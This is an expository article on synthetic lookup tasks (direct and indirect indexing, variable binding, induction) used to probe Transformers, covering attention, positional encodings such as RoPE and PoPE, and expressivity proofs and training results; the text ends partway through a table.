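# Synthetic tasks as probes of what Transformers can learn: indirect indexing, variable binding and induction-style retrieval

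## Lookup tasks, attention and positional encoding

A synthetic task is a small artificial problem whose examples and correct answers come from a computer program. Researchers use such tasks as probes, each meant to test one ability of a neural network in isolation. The networks are mostly Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A Transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. To predict well, it often has to retrieve an item from earlier in the sequence. It can find that item by its content (content lookup) or by its position (positional lookup). Answering "Which letter stands three places left of z?" takes both, because the model must find z by content and then count back three places. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding* (Gopalakrishnan, Csordás et al.,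 2026) calls a task of this form indirect indexing.

### Why researchers generate tasks by program

Lookup is hard to study in natural text because a model that correctly names a city mentioned two paragraphs earlier may have retrieved the name from the passage or learned it from web text during training. Random strings rule out the second explanation. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks without semantic content so that its results would reflect the architecture rather than knowledge stored in the weights.

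Synthetic tasks are also practical. A program generates each example together with its correct answer, so nobody has to label anything, and it can produce as many examples as training needs. The experimenter can control the difficulty by making the string longer, adding distractors or asking for more steps. Small tasks also take little compute. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 network designs on 16 synthetic tasks, using models of 150,000 to 200,000 parameters (adjustable weights). One training run took about seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card, and all 1,152 runs together took about 134 hours.

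### A short history

Tasks of this kind are much older than the Transformer. In *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, Schmidhuber (1991) simulated a car owner who drives for a random time, parks in one of three slots, leaves on business and later returns. Whenever an input unit named WHERE-IS-MY-CAR? switched on, the network had to output the car's current slot, despite random distractor inputs. It learned this within 6,000 time steps. The task is a form of variable binding because the name stays the same while its value changes between trips, and the network has to remember the current value.

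In the mid-1990s, researchers were proposing ways to train recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward, and were testing these methods on generated tasks with long delays. In *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tried to solve the same tasks by drawing every weight at random, testing the network, and repeating until one worked. On the "2-sequence problem", where only the first of 500 to 600 elements matters, this took 718 attempts on average, and 22 with a network of three parameters. Success on a task that random guessing can solve this quickly remains very weak evidence for a learning method. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that a different input format might make guessing slower, and they proposed a harder task (adding two marked numbers far apart in a long sequence) that guessing could not solve in reasonable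 time.

The recall and copying tasks in use today owe most to *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014). The paper's network had a separate memory, a table of rows that it could read and write. In the copy task, the network read a list of random binary vectors and then had to reproduce it. In associative recall, it read several items, was given one of them again, and had to return the item that had followed it. The network reached near-zero error on associative recall within about 30,000 training episodes, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had not done so after a million.

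The Neural Turing Machine could find a row in its memory in three ways. In lookup by content, it compared a search vector with every row and favoured the most similar. In lookup by location, it shifted its previous focus by a row or so. It could also combine the two, finding a row by content and then stepping to a neighbour, which is roughly an early form of indirect indexing. Graves and colleagues noted that content lookup is in principle more general than location lookup, because a row can contain its own address. In their experiments, though, a separate shift operation proved essential for some kinds of generalization.

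Since then, researchers have introduced new tasks faster than they have agreed on names for them. Zuhri and colleagues point out that the task of reversing a sequence is called "sequence reversal", "reverse" and "palindrome" in the literature. Recall tasks also differ in whether the model answers one query or many and whether distractors interrupt the pairs, so "recall" results from two papers may measure different things.

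### How attention looks things up

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer and dropped both recurrence and the separate memory table. Their model keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for every token and lets later tokens consult earlier ones directly. The part that does this is the attention head. From each token's vector a head computes three new ones, using learned matrices: a query (what to look for), a key (what the token can be found by) and a value (what the head copies if it finds it). For the token at position $t$, the head computes

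$$a_{ti}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i\le t}a_{ti}\,v_i .$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ is large when query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with $d_k$, the number of entries in a key. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and normalizes them into weights $a_{ti}$ that sum to one, and the output $o_t$ is the weighted average of the values. The causal mask restricts the sums to positions up to $t$, so that a model that predicts the next token cannot read it from the input.

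The sequence z k ? gives a toy example of lookup by content and lookup by position, where the question mark is the token that issues the query. Each key has four entries. The first two encode the token, with k as (1, 0), z as (0, 1) and the question mark as (0, 0). The last two encode its position, with first as (1, 0), second as (0, 1) and third as (−1, 0). The key for z, which comes first, is therefore (0, 1, 1, 0). The values are 10 for z, 20 for k and 0 for the question mark. The content query (0, 8, 0, 0) matches the letter z, and the positional query (0, 0, 0, 8) matches the second position.

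| Sequence | Query | Scores after dividing by 2 | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z k ? | content: "z" | 4, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 10.0 |
| z k ? | position: "second" | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 19.5 |
| k z ? | content: "z" | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 10.0 |
| k z ? | position: "second" | 0, 4, 0 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 10.0 |

When the letters swap places, the content query still attends to z, so its output stays at 10, while the positional query returns whatever is now second. Neither output is exact, because softmax always gives the wrong tokens a little weight, and these small weights can add up when there are thousands of tokens instead of three.

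### Positional encodings

The keys in the toy example contained the position by construction. The attention formula does not add this information. Apart from the mask, it treats the earlier tokens as an unordered set, so shuffling them leaves a single layer's output at the last token unchanged. Positional encoding supplies the order, and the choice of encoding matters a great deal for lookup.

Vaswani and colleagues added a sinusoidal encoding to each token's vector, a fixed pattern of sines and cosines of the token's position. Entry $2i$ is $\sin(pos/10000^{2i/d})$ and entry $2i+1$ is the matching cosine, where $d$ is the length of the vector. Each sine-cosine pair turns like a clock hand as the position increases. The fastest completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes nearly 63,000. They hoped this would make relative positions easy to learn, because shifting the position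 by a fixed number of tokens is a linear operation on the pattern. The sum also combines content and position in one vector, like a memory row that contains its own address.

**Learned positional encodings** use a table with one trainable vector per position. Vaswani and colleagues found that learned and sinusoidal encodings gave nearly identical translation quality, and preferred sinusoidal ones because they might handle sequences longer than those in training. Later results showed that they mostly don't. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a sinusoidal model on 512-token stretches of Wikipedia. Its predictions improved with up to 20 extra tokens, held level until about 50, and then got worse. Learned encodings are even more limited, because the table has no entry for positions beyond the training length.

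**ALiBi** (Attention with Linear Biases), proposed by Press and colleagues, leaves the token vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty from each attention score, equal to the distance between the two tokens times a fixed slope. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so the score for a token ten places back drops by 5 in the steepest head and about 0.04 in the flattest. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with ALiBi on sequences of 1,024 tokens predicted text at 2,048 tokens as well as a sinusoidal model trained at 2,048. This result is for text prediction, where recent words help most. Because the penalty only grows with distance, a head has no easy way to pick out the token exactly three places back, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also note.

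**RoPE.** Rotary position embedding is the usual choice in current language models, Llama 3 and Qwen3 among them. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Write $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by angle $\phi$. For a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$, one pair contributes to the score

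$$[R(t\theta)\,q]^{\top}[R(s\theta)\,k]=q^{\top}R(-t\theta)\,R(s\theta)\,k=q^{\top}R((s-t)\theta)\,k .$$

The first step uses the fact that transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and the second that successive rotations in a plane add their angles. The score therefore depends on the positions $t$ and $s$ only through their difference $s-t$. Suppose $\theta$ is 30 degrees and the query and key vectors point the same way before they are rotated. A query at position 5 turns by 150 degrees and a key at position 2 by 60, so they end up at right angles and the score is zero. At positions 105 and 102 both turn much further, but they are still at right angles, so the score is still zero.

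A single pair rotating 30 degrees per token returns to the same angle every 12 tokens, so it could not distinguish distances that differ by a multiple of 12. RoPE therefore gives each pair its own speed, $\theta_c=10000^{-2(c-1)/d}$ radians per token for pair $c$ of a vector with $d$ entries. In a head with 64 entries, the fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens and the slowest takes about 47,000. The head can use the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens and the slow pairs to distinguish near tokens from far ones.

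Training can also make a head prefer a certain distance. If the key's arrow starts 90 degrees ahead of the query's, the pair that turns 30 degrees per place matches best exactly three places back. But the starting angles come from the tokens' content, so a different letter can shift the preferred distance. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues designed a variant called PoPE (polar coordinate position embedding), in which content sets only the strength of a match and position sets only its angle.

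A Transformer with a causal mask can work without positional encoding, an arrangement known as NoPE. The mask provides information about order because each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. At position $t$, a head that weights all visible tokens equally gives the first one a weight of $1/t$, and later layers can compute $t$ from that weight.

### Four kinds of lookup task

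| Task | Example input | Answer | Lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct indexing | 0 1 1 0 1, place 4 | 0 | positional |
| Indirect indexing | Q m N l C z X, z, −3 | N | content, then positional by a stated offset |
| Variable binding | a=7, b=a, b? | 7 | content, once per link, each with a step from name to value |
| Induction-style retrieval | k 4 m 9 p 2 m | 9 | content, then one step right |

The tasks in the second and fourth rows look alike because in both, the model finds a token by its content and then moves to another position. In induction-style retrieval, the move is always one place to the right, so training can build it into the weights. An induction head performs this task by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it. In indirect indexing, the size and direction of the move are part of the question and change with every example,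 so the model has to convert "−3" into a movement that starts from the position of z.

Several related tasks have their own names. In associative recall, the model sees a list of key–value pairs and must return the value for one key. In multi-query associative recall (MQAR), it must return the values for several keys. The version in *Tasklets* has 128 tokens of pairs followed by 32 queries. A k-hop induction task chains k induction-style lookups, each starting from the result of the previous one. In the n-gram retrieval task of Pantazopoulos and colleagues, the model sees a short run of tokens and must return the tokens that followed the same run earlier. In their position retrieval task, the model sees a token and must return its position, which is the reverse of direct indexing.

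### Reading the scores

An accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without performing the lookup. Chance is 50% for direct indexing on random bits and 1/52, or 1.9%, for a task whose answer is one of the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. The right chance level also depends on what information the guesser may use. If the string contains 20 different letters, a model that has learned only that the answer is always in the string will score 5% by guessing among them.

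Normalized accuracy puts tasks with different chance levels on one scale. If $a$ is the measured accuracy and $b$ the chance level, it is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

The formula comes from assuming that the model solves a share $p$ of the examples and guesses on the rest, so that $a=p+(1-p)b$. Solving for $p$ gives the expression above. An accuracy of 75% becomes 0.50 on a task with two equally likely answers, and 0.745 on the one with 52. The scale runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. Examples rarely split so neatly into solved and guessed, so the number is better read as a common scale than as a literal share.

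Accuracy also depends on whether answers are scored individually or by example. On multi-query recall, Zuhri and colleagues count an example as correct only if all 32 answers are right. A model that gets each answer right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would score about 72%.

Results can also vary with the seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Careful experimenters therefore repeat the training with different seeds and report the spread. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used three seeds for indirect indexing, which is enough to show that results vary but too few to estimate reliably by how much.

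A model can answer a lookup question in a single forward pass or after writing out its reasoning. In a single pass, the input goes through the layers once, so every lookup in a chain has to fit within a fixed number of layers. With written reasoning, the model produces intermediate text and reads it back as input, so it can do one easy lookup at a time. Given a=7, b=a, c=b and the question c?, it can write "c is b, b is a, a is 7". Zuhri and colleagues score a single pass, so a failure in their tests does not establish that the same model would fail if it could write out its steps.

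### Expressible, learnable, length-generalizing

"Transformers can do this task" may mean any of three things. A task is expressible if some setting of the weights gives the right answers, even if no one can find it. It is learnable if training with a given budget of data and time finds such weights. A trained model length-generalizes if it also answers correctly on inputs longer than any it saw in training. Each of these implies the ones before it, at least for the lengths in question, but not the ones after it.

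Whether a Transformer can express a lookup task is settled by proof, and the results depend on seemingly trivial details of the task's format. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer Transformer that performs direct indexing when the number of the position to retrieve comes at the end of the input. An earlier theorem had ruled this out, but only for a version in which the model answers at an extra blank token after the number. *Indexing* (2026) proves that when the number comes first, one small layer cannot do the task but two can.

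A model can also learn a task well at its training lengths and still fail on longer inputs. The LSTM of Graves and colleagues learned to copy lists of up to 20 vectors almost perfectly but failed on longer ones. Their Neural Turing Machine, trained on the same lists, copied 50 vectors with very few mistakes. At 120 vectors, it duplicated one, which shifted everything after it by one step.

Positional encoding alone can affect how easily a Transformer learns a lookup task and how well it generalizes to longer strings. Pantazopoulos and colleagues trained models of roughly 150 million parameters on n-gram retrieval in strings of up to 100 tokens. The Transformer with RoPE needed much less data than the one with no positional encoding. They then took models with perfect accuracy at the training lengths and tested them on strings of up to 1,000 tokens. There, the RoPE model generalized poorly,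 and the model with no positional encoding did better.

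## What proofs say a Transformer can look up, and whether training finds it

In direct indexing, a Transformer needs one more layer when the wanted position is given before the string than when it is given after. A recurrent network does better when the position comes first, and the order makes a much bigger difference. In *Indexing*, Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia worked out how many small layers several designs need for direct indexing in the two formats. A layer is small if its number of parameters grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, the length of the string, so log n parameters would qualify but √n would not.

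| Design | Number first | Number last |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, with or without causal mask | 2 | 1 |
| Linear attention, no mask | 2 | 2 |
| Linear attention, causal mask | 2 | no fixed number |
| State-space model | 2 | no fixed number |
| Recurrent network | 1 | no fixed number |

Linear attention replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a product of one function of the query and another of the key, so the model can keep a running total instead of storing every earlier token. State-space models, such as Mamba, are recurrent models that update their state by a linear rule.

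### Why a small state cannot hold the string

When the number comes last, a recurrent network reads all the bits before it receives the question. Its state, a list of d numbers, must then allow a correct answer to each of the n possible questions. Any two of the 2ⁿ possible strings differ in at least one answer, so each string needs its own state. If every number in the state has p bits, the state can take at most 2^(dp) values, so dp must be at least n.

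This count fails for exact real numbers, because a single real number can hold the whole string in its digits. *Indexing* covers that case by counting the work needed to extract a bit. Suppose the network computes its answer from p state numbers in t arithmetic steps. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of questions on which varying the state can produce every pattern of answers. An older theorem limits this size to a constant times t²p². Indexing requires every pattern on all n questions, so tp must grow at least as fast as √n. Small layers do not meet this requirement, even when a fixed number of them are stacked.

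Softmax attention avoids the bottleneck because it keeps a key and a value for every token and compares the keys with the query only after the number has arrived. One head is enough. If position k is encoded as (cos k, sin k) and the number i as (cos i, sin i), their dot product is cos(i − k), which is largest at k = i. Multiplying the dot product by a large constant makes the softmax put nearly all its weight there. The constant has to be very large for long strings because some wrong tokens score almost as high as the correct one. For example, 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so a token 44 places from the correct one scores 0.9998, while the correct one scores 1.

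The one-layer solution fails when the number comes first and the model answers at a blank token at the end. The blank token issues the same query whatever the number is, so its attention output has the form

$$\frac{\alpha(i)+\beta(\sigma)}{\gamma(i)+\rho(\sigma)},$$

where i is the number and σ the string. The bits affect the answer only through β and ρ, a short list of totals that does not depend on i. These totals play the part of the recurrent network's state, and the same argument rules them out. A second layer repairs the problem. In the first layer every bit's token looks back at the number. The layer's feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, then compares the number with the token's own position and marks the token if they agree. In the second layer the blank token attends to the marked one. A recurrent network can do all this in one layer, by carrying i along and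 storing the bit it meets at position i.

The formula also explains why one-layer indexing depends on where the model answers. In the construction in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, the model answers at the number, so that token's query can select the right position. If the model instead answers at a blank token after the number, the number only adds its own terms to the two sums, just as it does when it comes first.

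### Training on direct indexing

Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia also trained small models, with vectors of 16 numbers, on strings of 8 to 64 bits. They used five seeds and counted a run as successful if it ever reached 100% on 2,000 held-out examples. Designs with a small solution succeeded in 158 of 160 runs. The others succeeded in 70 of 75 runs at 8 bits, 51 at 16, 13 at 32 and none at 64. Many of these failures were partial; for example, four-layer causal linear attention still averaged 85% at 64 bits when the number came last.

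The 158 successes somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because the researchers had already picked the position encoding that worked best. Before the main runs, they compared five encodings on designs that have a small solution. The best one gives each token its position as a fraction of the string's length, together with the square of that fraction, and it succeeded in 26 of 27 runs at 64 bits. Sinusoidal encoding succeeded in 18 of 27 and learned encoding in 8 of 27. RoPE, which they tried only with softmax attention, succeeded in 6 of 12. The existence proofs use whatever encoding is convenient, so they guarantee nothing about RoPE in particular.

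The successful models also did not learn a rule that carries over to other lengths. Those trained on 64-bit strings scored 50% on 128-bit strings and 51% on 32-bit strings, which is chance level. Their position encoding may be partly responsible, since it measures position relative to the training length.

### Induction and chains of lookups

Induction-style retrieval is also hard for a single layer. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a layer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits per number can do it on inputs of length n only if hmp grows at least in proportion to n.

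Their proof turns the layer into a message between two people. Alice has k bits and Bob has a position. Alice may send one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his position. Alice doesn't know the position, so she has to send at least k bits. Now suppose that a one-layer model can do induction. Alice and Bob write a sequence together. Before the bit he wants, Bob puts a question mark, and before every other bit he puts a 0. A final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice's bits are 1 0 1 1 and Bob wants the second, they get

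0 1 ? 0 0 1 0 1 ?

The induction answer is the token that followed the earlier question mark, here 0, which is Bob's bit. Alice and Bob both know the last token's query. Attention is a ratio of two sums over tokens, so Alice can add up the contributions of her own tokens and send only the totals, which takes about hmp bits. No message shorter than k bits can work, so hmp must be at least proportional to k.

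A two-layer Transformer can do induction-style retrieval with a constant number of heads, vectors of constant size and about log n bits of precision. In the first layer, each position copies the token to its left. In the second, the current position attends to a position whose copy matches the current token. In the sequence k 4 m 9 p 2 m, the position holding 9 has a copy of m, so the final m attends to that position and retrieves the 9. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that the first layer can work by position alone and the second by content alone, although retrieval also needs some preference for the latest occurrence when a token occurs several times. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers are also enough to match a run of tokens of any length.

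The one-layer bound only weakly constrains large models. A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has an hmp of 65,536, and such models have dozens of layers. The bound is more useful for explaining why very small models need a second layer.

A single small layer also cannot compose two lookups. In function composition, the input lists the values of two functions f and g, and the model must return g(f(i)). For example, to find who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year a certain singer was born, the model must first look up the birth year and then the winner for that year. As *Indexing* recounts, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in 2024 that one layer with few parameters and low precision cannot do this, and a 2025 paper by Kozachinskiy and others removed the condition on precision.

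Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that depth proportional to log k is enough for k-hop induction, rather than a layer for every lookup, because the number of hops covered can double with each layer. First, every token finds the position one hop away. Each token then looks at that position and copies the destination stored there, which is two hops from its own position. The next two rounds reach four and eight hops, so 16 hops take four rounds of copying. The causal mask does not block these lookups, because a hop never leads to a later position.

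The same paper argues that much shallower models of limited size cannot do the task, but this argument rests on the unproved conjecture that computers with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2. The conjecture is relevant because a layer of attention resembles a round of messages between computers. Causal masking can increase the number of layers needed for other chains, though. *Indexing* cites a 2025 proof by Chen, Peng and Wu that small causal Transformers need k layers for one version of k-fold function composition, while Transformers without the mask need only about log k.

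### Solving indirect indexing by hand

A common way to show that a Transformer can express a task is to write down weights that perform it, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) collects building blocks for doing so. The lookups described so far are enough for indirect indexing. For example, the string Q m N l C z X followed by the question z −3 has nine tokens, and the model should answer N at the last one. Suppose each token's vector contains its symbol, its position j and j².

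1. In layer 1, the last token attends one place back and copies the letter z.
2. In layer 2, it looks for z by content. Both position 6 and position 8 match, since the question contains a z too, but a small penalty on later positions tips the choice to 6. The value that the head copies is the position itself, 6.
3. The feed-forward part of layer 2 adds the offset: 6 − 3 = 3.
4. In layer 3, the last token attends to position 3 and copies N.

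The fetch in the last step can use the attention score from *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*. For a target position k and a token at position j it is

$$4\gamma kj-2\gamma j^2 = 2\gamma k^2-2\gamma (j-k)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the same for every token, so it cancels in the softmax. The second is zero at the target and decreases on either side of it. With γ = 2, the N receives about 96% of the weight.

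As with direct indexing, the number of layers needed depends on the question's format. If the question reads −3 z, the model answers at the z. In layer 1, one head can find the earlier z and copy its position while another copies the offset from one place back. The feed-forward part adds the offset to the position, and layer 2 fetches the answer, so two layers are enough.

This method is more error-prone on long strings, because the head in step 2 copies a weighted average of positions and a little stray attention can shift the result by several places. If the named letter stands at position 900 of 1,000, and 1% of the weight is spread over tokens whose average position is 450, the head returns 895.5 and the model fetches a letter four or five places from the right one. A model whose attention is sharp enough for strings of 20 letters may well fail at this length.

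All this is still necessary with a relative encoding such as RoPE, because RoPE encodes distance from the token that issues the query, while the offset in the question is counted from the named letter. In the example, the target is six places back from the last token. If the z moves one place to the left, giving Q m N l z C X, the answer to the same question becomes m, seven places back. In general the distance is t − p − o, where t is the position of the last token, p that of the named letter and o the offset. A head cannot select the token at this distance until an earlier layer has found p.

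RoPE also makes finding p harder. It rotates queries and keys but not values, so a head that attends to z copies the letter without its position. The model first has to encode position another way, for instance from the causal mask, as a model with no positional encoding does. Later it has to convert the distance it has computed into an angle for the final query. Suitable weights may exist, but they have to do more than make a head attend at a fixed distance.

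When the possible offsets are few, a model can avoid the arithmetic. In layer 1, separate heads can copy the letters one, two and three places to the left of the z in the string into that z's position, and RoPE suits such heads well. In layer 2, the last token attends to that z and retrieves the third letter. For offsets to the right, the causal mask prevents z from attending to the target, so the target has to store the z instead. This shortcut fails at any offset without its own head. High accuracy on a fixed range of offsets is therefore weak evidence that a model adds positions.

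### What training finds

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with training results. Their suite has 19 rows of tasks, some covering several settings, that range from direct indexing to balanced brackets and paths in graphs. In the main experiment, they trained Transformers with four layers, four heads and RoPE on inputs of size 8 to 256, using training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples and five seeds. They counted a task as learned if at least one seed reached 90% normalized accuracy at size 256.

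| Theory | What stands in for the Transformer | Direct indexing | 1-hop | 2-hop, 3-hop | Rows matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | heads that each pick exactly one token | hard | easy | easy | 15 of 19 |
| AC⁰ | circuits of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT gates | easy | easy | easy | 12 of 19 |
| TC⁰ | the same circuits plus gates that test whether a sum passes a threshold | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 |
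| C-RASP | programs that count earlier tokens with a given property | hard | hard | hard | 16 of 19 |
| MPC | computers with limited memory that exchange messages | easy | easy | easy | 10 of 19 |
| BAPO | a narrow channel from the earlier part of the input to the later | easy | easy | easy | 12 of 19 |
| Sensitivity | a learner that fails if single-bit changes often alter the answer | easy | – | – | 6 of 9 |
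| *Result of training* | | *learned* | *learned* | *not learned* | |

The models learned direct indexing and 1-hop induction at every size. They learned 2-hop induction only at size 8 and did not learn 3-hop induction at any size.

The last column of the table needs careful reading because training failed on 11 of the 19 rows. A theory that predicted failure on every row would have matched 11, one more than TC⁰ or MPC. C-RASP has the best score, but two of its three misses are direct indexing and 1-hop induction, the simplest lookups in the suite. In C-RASP, information moves between positions only through counts, which corresponds to attention that weights all earlier tokens equally, so it can't match a query with a key. It therefore predicts that 2-hop and 3-hop induction are hard for the same reason as 1-hop induction. Because the models learned 1-hop induction, the two correct predictions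 are weak evidence for that reason.

Altabaa and colleagues also compared retrieval with and without query–key matching. For a family of retrieval tasks with a size parameter m, they proved that a C-RASP program, which lacks this matching, needs a length of at least about 2ᵐ/m, while a single softmax head needs a width proportional to m. At m = 20, ignoring constant factors, the program needs a length of at least roughly 52,000 and the head needs a width of 20.

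The failure on two and three hops is puzzling because, by the doubling argument, four layers are enough for three hops. Sanford and colleagues had also found that trained Transformers do learn k-hop induction, with the depth they need following the logarithmic rule. One difference is that Sanford's task has an answer at every position, so a single sequence can supply many training examples, whereas Altabaa and colleagues scored only the last token. Altabaa and colleagues also trained on each value of k separately. A model trained on mixed k could learn one hop first and build on it, which might explain the earlier success, but they did not train one.

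Some evidence suggests that the amount of feedback matters. In a task called Edge Existence, the model reads a list of arrows between nodes and must say whether a particular arrow is on it. Models failed to learn this when only the final answer was labelled. When every arrow in the list was labelled too, they learned it at every size except 128, where the best seed came close. But this version also moved the question to the front of the list, which may explain part of the improvement.

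The training budget was also modest, at 524,288 examples per run, counting repeats. In the *Indexing* experiments, a one-layer softmax model trained on direct indexing of 64 bits went through a median of about nine million examples before training stopped. So "never learned" means not learned within this budget, and a longer run might give a different result.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that the number of examples needed to learn a good solution grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Their bound for L layers and W weights is proportional to LW log(TW), where T is the length. For a model with three million weights, going from 8 tokens to 256 raises the bound by about 20%. The result applies to hard attention, in which each head attends only to its highest-scoring tokens, and assumes a learner that always finds weights that fit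 the data. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find such weights, which may explain the difficulty with several hops.

Altabaa and colleagues tested length generalization separately, training on sizes 8 to 32 and testing up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and positional encoding. In five of these, at least one seed learned a solution to 1-hop induction that worked at every length tested. Relative encodings worked best for 1-hop induction, and sinusoidal encodings worked best for direct indexing. The direct indexing tests queried only the first 20 positions, so longer inputs added distractors but no new positions to retrieve.

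### Do short programs predict length generalization?

RASP-L is a small programming language for the operations of a causal Transformer. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues proposed the RASP-L conjecture, which holds that a Transformer tends to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at all lengths and no shorter program fits the training data. The intuition is that training favours simple programs, so the simplest program that fits the training data needs to work on longer inputs too.

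Zhou and colleagues had checked this on a few tasks they designed. In the master's thesis *Beyond Memorization*, Cheng (2025) generated 1,382 tasks on binary strings by automatically combining RASP-L functions, keeping only the shortest program for each behaviour. Cheng trained six-layer models on 137 of these tasks. The models were almost perfect at the lengths seen in training but scored close to zero on longer strings.

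Part of the failure was in stopping at the right length. On one task, which required finding the most frequent symbol and repeating it once for every input symbol, the model scored 0% at lengths 41 to 50. When Cheng fixed the output at the correct length, it scored 93%. Across the generated tasks, this helped only one group, whose outputs consisted largely of a single repeated symbol. Cheng also tested whether repeated tokens interfere with induction heads, since almost any short pattern in a binary string has occurred before. Inserting unique English words as landmarks made no difference.

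Cheng concludes that the conjecture fails, but the thesis does not quite test it. The conjecture concerns programs that predict one token at a time, while Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output. Cheng's token-selection function also lacks the causal mask, so the programs can look ahead in ways that RASP-L forbids. The training lengths are unclear too, because the thesis describes the training data as having lengths 21 to 30, but its results treat lengths up to 20 as seen in training and 21 to 30 as new. The thesis does establish that automatically generated tasks of this kind can be much harder than hand-picked ones.

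If the conjecture is right, a model trained on short strings should handle longer ones for induction, but the conjecture gives no reason to expect this for indirect indexing with an arbitrary offset. RASP-L lets a program compare positions and step to the next or previous one, but it does not allow general arithmetic on them. Induction needs only one step to the right, so its program is short. Indirect indexing requires adding the offset to a position, which RASP-L does not allow.

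## The indirect indexing experiment

A Transformer with a few layers can express indirect indexing, but it doesn't always learn to do so in training. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared six positional encodings by training models on the task. Models with RoPE answered 11% of the test questions correctly, while models with PoPE, the encoding they propose, answered 95%. They attribute the gap to RoPE mixing content and position in a single match.

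### The dataset and the training runs

A program draws between 20 and 40 different letters at random from the 52 upper- and lower-case ones. It then picks one letter of the string and an offset from −15 to +15, where minus means left and plus means right. One of the published examples is

`TzbkWoKDyscBepYvfwxEVQtgPa, c, -8, b`

The c is the 11th letter of the string. Counting eight letters to the left gives s, y, D, K, o, W, k and b, so the answer is b, the third letter. No letter occurs twice in a string, so there is only one place to start counting.

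Each character is a separate token, so the model receives an offset of −15 as a minus sign, a 1 and a 5, and has to combine them into a number. Its input is everything up to the last comma, at most 47 tokens, and only its prediction of the answer counts towards the training loss.

The training set contains one million examples, and the validation and test sets contain 10,000 each. The model has eight layers with eight attention heads each, and its token vectors have 512 entries. With feed-forward layers of the usual width, it has about 25 million parameters. Each run took 100,000 steps of 64 examples, or 6.4 passes through the training set. The learning rate, which scales the size of each weight update, peaked at 0.0002 and then fell to a tenth of that. The researchers used these settings for both the RoPE and PoPE models and trained each with three seeds. They kept the training set fairly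 small to see how efficiently a model with each encoding learns from limited data.

### How content shifts the match in RoPE

For one pair of numbers, RoPE contributes $q^{\top}R((s-t)\theta)\,k$ to the attention score. The query is at position $t$, the key is at position $s$, and the pair turns by an angle $\theta$ per place. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues rewrite this in polar form, so that each pair becomes an arrow with a length $\mu$ and an angle $\phi$. The query arrow is a horizontal arrow of length $\mu_q$ rotated by $\phi_q$, and the key arrow is a horizontal arrow of length $\mu_k$ rotated by $\phi_k$. Substituting both gives

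$$\begin{bmatrix}\mu_q & 0\end{bmatrix}R(-\phi_q)\,R((s-t)\theta)\,R(\phi_k)\begin{bmatrix}\mu_k\\ 0\end{bmatrix}=\mu_q\,\mu_k\cos\big((s-t)\theta+\phi_k-\phi_q\big).$$

The three rotations combine into one rotation by the sum of their angles. The zeros pick out its top-left entry, which is the cosine of that sum. The full score is the sum of this expression over all pairs.

For a purely positional lookup, the angle inside the cosine should depend only on the distance between the two tokens, but it also contains $\phi_k-\phi_q$, which depends on their content. *LLM Biases* (2026) separately derives the same mixture of position and content, and notes that it makes a clean positional factor hard to isolate.

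Suppose a head should attend to the token three places back, and has a single pair that turns 30 degrees per place. The query and the keys for the letters k and m all have length 1, with angles of 0, 90 and 30 degrees respectively. A letter $D$ places back scores $\cos(\phi_k-30^\circ D)$, where $\phi_k$ is the angle of its key. This score is highest three places back for k but one place back for m. In the sequences below, the query comes from the question mark, and x has a key of length zero, so it always scores 0.

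| Sequence | Score three places back | Score two places back | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| k m x ? | k: cos 0° = 1.00 | m: cos(−30°) = 0.87 | three places back |
| m k x ? | m: cos(−60°) = 0.50 | k: cos 30° = 0.87 | two places back |

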